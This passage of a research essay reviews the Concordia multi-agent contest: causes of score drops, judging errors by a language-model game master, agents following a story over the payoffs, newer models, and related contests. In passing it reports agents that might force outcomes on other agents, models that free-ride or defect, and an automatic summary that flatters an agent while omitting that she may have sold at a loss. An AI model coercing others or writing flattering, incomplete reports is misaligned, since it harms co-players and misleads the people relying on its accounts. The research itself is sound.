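Several entrants scored lower in the final than in development, and overfitting may not be the only reason. The organizers also put less cooperative background characters into some of the final scenarios, to check that agents could protect themselves. Even an agent that generalizes perfectly might score lower with such characters. Testing the rational agent on both sets of scenarios would help separate the two explanations, because nobody had tuned it to the public ones.

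The judge is another source of error. In Melting Pot, a program counts exactly how many apples a player has eaten, whereas in Concordia a language model may have to decide whether a speech persuaded a crowd or whether two merchants agreed on a price. If it misreads a conversation, the mistake becomes part of the official record and affects everything that follows.

Designers can reduce this risk by limiting what the game master can make up. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), a study of simulated governments, used a game master that only reacts to what agents do and a consent check that prevents one agent from forcing another to act. Without such a check, an agent could write that the boss gives in and raises everyone's wages, and the game master might accept it.

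The haggling transcript shows that a language model can also misjudge behaviour after the fact. An automatic summary praised Maeve for her adaptability, patience and cooperative intent. But Maeve had told Linnea that she paid two coins for each apple, and she lowered her price to one and a quarter. She may have been bluffing, or cutting her losses on damaged stock. If she was telling the truth, though, she was selling at a loss, which the summary doesn't mention.

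High scores can be ambiguous too, because an agent may be following the game's story rather than its payoffs. In *Same Method, Different Task*, Downes, Milletich and Hirst (2026) told groups of four agents that they were drawing on a shared stock. In one version, agents needed to withdraw an average of at least 13.75 units per period to survive all eight periods. The stock could never collapse, and one agent's withdrawals had no effect on the others, but between 22 and 32 per cent of the agents, depending on the model, still took too little and went bankrupt.

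Downes and colleagues think the agents were acting out a script about conserving a shared resource, though they can't rule out other explanations. In most Concordia scenarios, the story and the payoffs both favour cooperation, so a good score doesn't show which of them guided the agent. Scenarios in which the two conflict would show whether the agent follows the story or the payoffs.

### Newer models, software and contests

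Smith and colleagues tested only Gemma 2 9B, and no one seems to have published a rerun of the contest with models from 2025 or 2026. The score of 0.426 therefore reflects what a small 2024 model could do with various scaffolds and is a poor guide to current models.

Evidence from other games doesn't settle how newer models would do in Concordia. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* reports that recent models consistently defect in one-off social dilemmas, with or without reasoning. Downes and colleagues describe more mixed findings. Zhu and colleagues found that reasoning models respond more to incentives than chat models do, while Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models become free riders in public goods games. Downes and colleagues reconcile these findings by suggesting that better reasoning makes a model follow the stated payoffs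 more closely, whether they reward cooperation or defection. If that is right, newer models should score higher in Concordia, whose scenarios mostly reward cooperation, but still defect in games that reward defection. A higher score would then be evidence of competence, but not of a general willingness to cooperate.

Concordia has been redesigned since the contest. *Multi-Actor Generative Artificial Intelligence as a Game Engine* (Vezhnevets, Matyas and colleagues, 2025) describes the new version, in which players and game masters are both built from interchangeable components. A designer can write strict rules in code for one part of a game and leave another part to the language model. Players can act all at once, take turns or act whenever they like. Researchers can also diagnose failures by swapping components. If an agent keeps failing at negotiation, for example, they can replace its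 planning component and see whether it improves.

Much of the recent work with Concordia simulates people and institutions instead of ranking agents, and it doesn't always use recent models. *Stabilising Generative Models of Attitude Change* (2026), which recreates psychology experiments, still used Gemma 2.

A related contest by other organizers ran in August 2026. According to the IAB Workshop's *The GLEE Competition*, it offered $6,000 in prizes for bargaining, negotiation and persuasion. Entrants' agents played live against other agents and against people, who could also enter the competition. Neither the Melting Pot contest nor the Concordia contest had human opponents, who are another kind of unfamiliar co-player. Ratings from live play won't be directly comparable with later ones, though, unless some of the same players take part again.
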